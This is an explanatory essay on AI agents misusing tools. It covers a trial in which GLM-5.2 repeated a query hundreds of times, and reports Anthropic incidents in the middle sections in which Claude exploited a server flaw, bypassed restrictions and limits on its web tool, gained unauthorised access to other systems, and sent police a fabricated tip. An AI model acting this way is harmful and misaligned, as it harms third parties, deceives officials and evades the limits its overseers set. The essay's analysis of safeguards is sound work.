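An agent with working tools can still use them badly. The software company Funnel has an internal agent called Reef that answers questions about the company's finances, sales and customers. The October 2026 post *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a trial in which Funnel randomly assigned each new task to either Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

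| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per call to the model | 7.8 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Average tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |
| Average time per task | 14% longer | – |

GLM was more than twice as fast as Opus at each step but finished later, so a company that compared the two by response time alone would have picked the slower one overall. GLM's extra model calls don't explain this on their own. If each tool call went with one model call, GLM would have spent about 148 seconds per task on model calls and Opus about 199. Running the tools must have taken up the difference, and about 12 seconds per tool call would be enough to make GLM 14% slower overall.

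In two runs, GLM sent the same successful database query 113 and 254 times. In one of them, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of a result. The query was deterministic, so unless the data changed, every call after the first returned no new information.

A safeguard triggered by errors would have missed this, because every query succeeded. Lewis's managed harness, for example, stepped in when a model repeated a failing command. Funnel needed a safeguard that detected repeated requests whether or not they succeeded.

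The author mostly blames the harness. Some of Funnel's saved instructions named tables and fields that did not exist, the tools did not make clear what a successful result contained, and nothing stopped a model from repeating itself. The author concludes that "agent harnesses matter as much as model intelligence."

Much of the blame is fair, because a tool that returns 20 rows out of 5,000 should indicate that the result is partial and either how to get the rest or that the rest can't be retrieved. Otherwise, even a careful person might mistake the preview for the whole result. That would arguably be worse than asking again, because nobody would notice the missing rows. A limit of three identical queries would also have had almost no downside for Funnel.

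But the experiment varied only the model, so it is evidence about models. Opus got past most of the problems despite having the same misleading instructions and 20-row preview. Random assignment makes it unlikely that Opus had easier tasks. To show that harnesses matter as much, Funnel would also have had to assign tasks at random to the old and repaired tools. The post says GLM-5.2 now works well, which suggests that the repairs helped, but it gives no figures, and Funnel has since moved to GLM-5.3.

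The averages are also hard to interpret because the post doesn't report how many tasks there were. The two runaway runs made 365 unnecessary calls between them. If GLM handled about 45 tasks, those calls would account for the whole gap of eight calls per task, but if it handled a thousand, they would explain very little of it. The post also doesn't report how often each model answered correctly, and making 19 calls is better than making 11 if only the model that makes 19 gets the answer right.

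### When the action itself is the mistake

Repeating a query wastes time and money but doesn't change the database. Mistakes do more harm when a tool can change something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated 9 October 2026, described several kinds of action Claude had taken on real websites and systems during testing and internal work. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and got around limits on its own web-page tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

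IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a local police department a tip about a homicide. The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone matching the description, though a language model can't have seen anyone. Without tools, the same fiction would have stayed in a chat window, where a person could delete it.

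The tools worked in all of these cases. The form accepted the text and the server ran the commands, so better connections would not have prevented any of this. A more capable model might have made fewer such mistakes, but it might also have found more ways around a restriction.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. A model uses the same connection to read current pages and to send things to them, so an evaluation without it can't measure how well the model finds live information unless somebody builds a copy of the relevant websites.

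The value of letting an agent act depends on how often its actions cause harm. Suppose each action taken without human approval saves $2 of someone's time, and each harmful one costs $50,000 to fix. Letting the agent act then saves money only if fewer than one action in 25,000 is harmful. These figures are invented, but any such calculation needs the rate of harmful actions, which incident reports seldom provide.

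Even a company with complete records of its tests can have trouble stating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. That search missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million.

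The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mostly because the larger set includes a huge number of runs that could not have caused such an incident. Neither rate applies to an ordinary customer's agent. In the four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

Incident reports also leave out the benefits, because each one starts with a failure and works backwards, whereas a trial counts good and bad results in both groups. The October cases therefore don't show that agents do more harm than good on real websites, nor does the small number of cases show that agents are safe.

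### Replacing a shell with narrow tools

A developer can give an agent partial access by restricting which actions it can take. Saxton (2026) describes doing this at home in *The best thing I did for my agents*. In July, Saxton had nine agents that mostly worked through a shell, a command line that can run almost any program on a computer. By October, Saxton had replaced the shell with a few single-purpose tools for the agent that manages containers (packages that each run one piece of software).

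The tool for installing updates has the most instructive design. It guards against a change in state between the approval and the action:

1. Software that watches for updates reports that a new version is available, say 2.4.
2. The agent asks for permission, and Saxton approves version 2.4.
3. The agent calls the update tool with the name of the service and the approved version.
4. The tool checks which version the watcher reports now. If it has become 2.5, the tool refuses.
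5. If the versions match, the tool installs the update, then reports the state it finds afterwards instead of assuming that the update worked.

Without step 4, the agent could install something nobody had approved, even if both the agent and the tool had followed their instructions. A new version could still appear between the check and the installation, but that gap lasts only moments, while without the check it might have lasted hours.

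Saxton also keeps a list of services that the agent must not touch. An early version of the check compared names, but the container software also accepts an identification number, or just the start of one, so a request that used a protected service's number would have passed. Saxton found the flaw before putting the tool into use and made the tool translate every request into the service's standard name before checking the list. If the list is missing or damaged, the tool refuses every request, because it would otherwise treat the list as empty.

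A better model would still need these precautions. In the update example, the model may have reasoned perfectly from the information it had when it made the request, but the world changed afterwards. In the list example, the rule was faulty. Ordinary deterministic code should handle both problems.

This is one person's account of a home system, with no count of mistakes before and after the change. Saxton says the narrow tools helped the system more than a tenth agent would have, which is believable but was not measured. The drawbacks are an extra reading before every change, an extra step to look up each name, and a list with tests that Saxton has to maintain.

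In the coding experiments, agents with little more than a command line did about as well as agents with many special tools. Those experiments measured how many tasks the agents finished, usually on a copy of the code where a bad command could do no lasting damage, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this experience. A shell lets an agent do things nobody planned for, which is useful but also risky on a computer that other people depend on. The agent that looks after Saxton's containers can no longer improvise repairs that its tools don't cover, so some jobs it once did alone now have to wait for Saxton.
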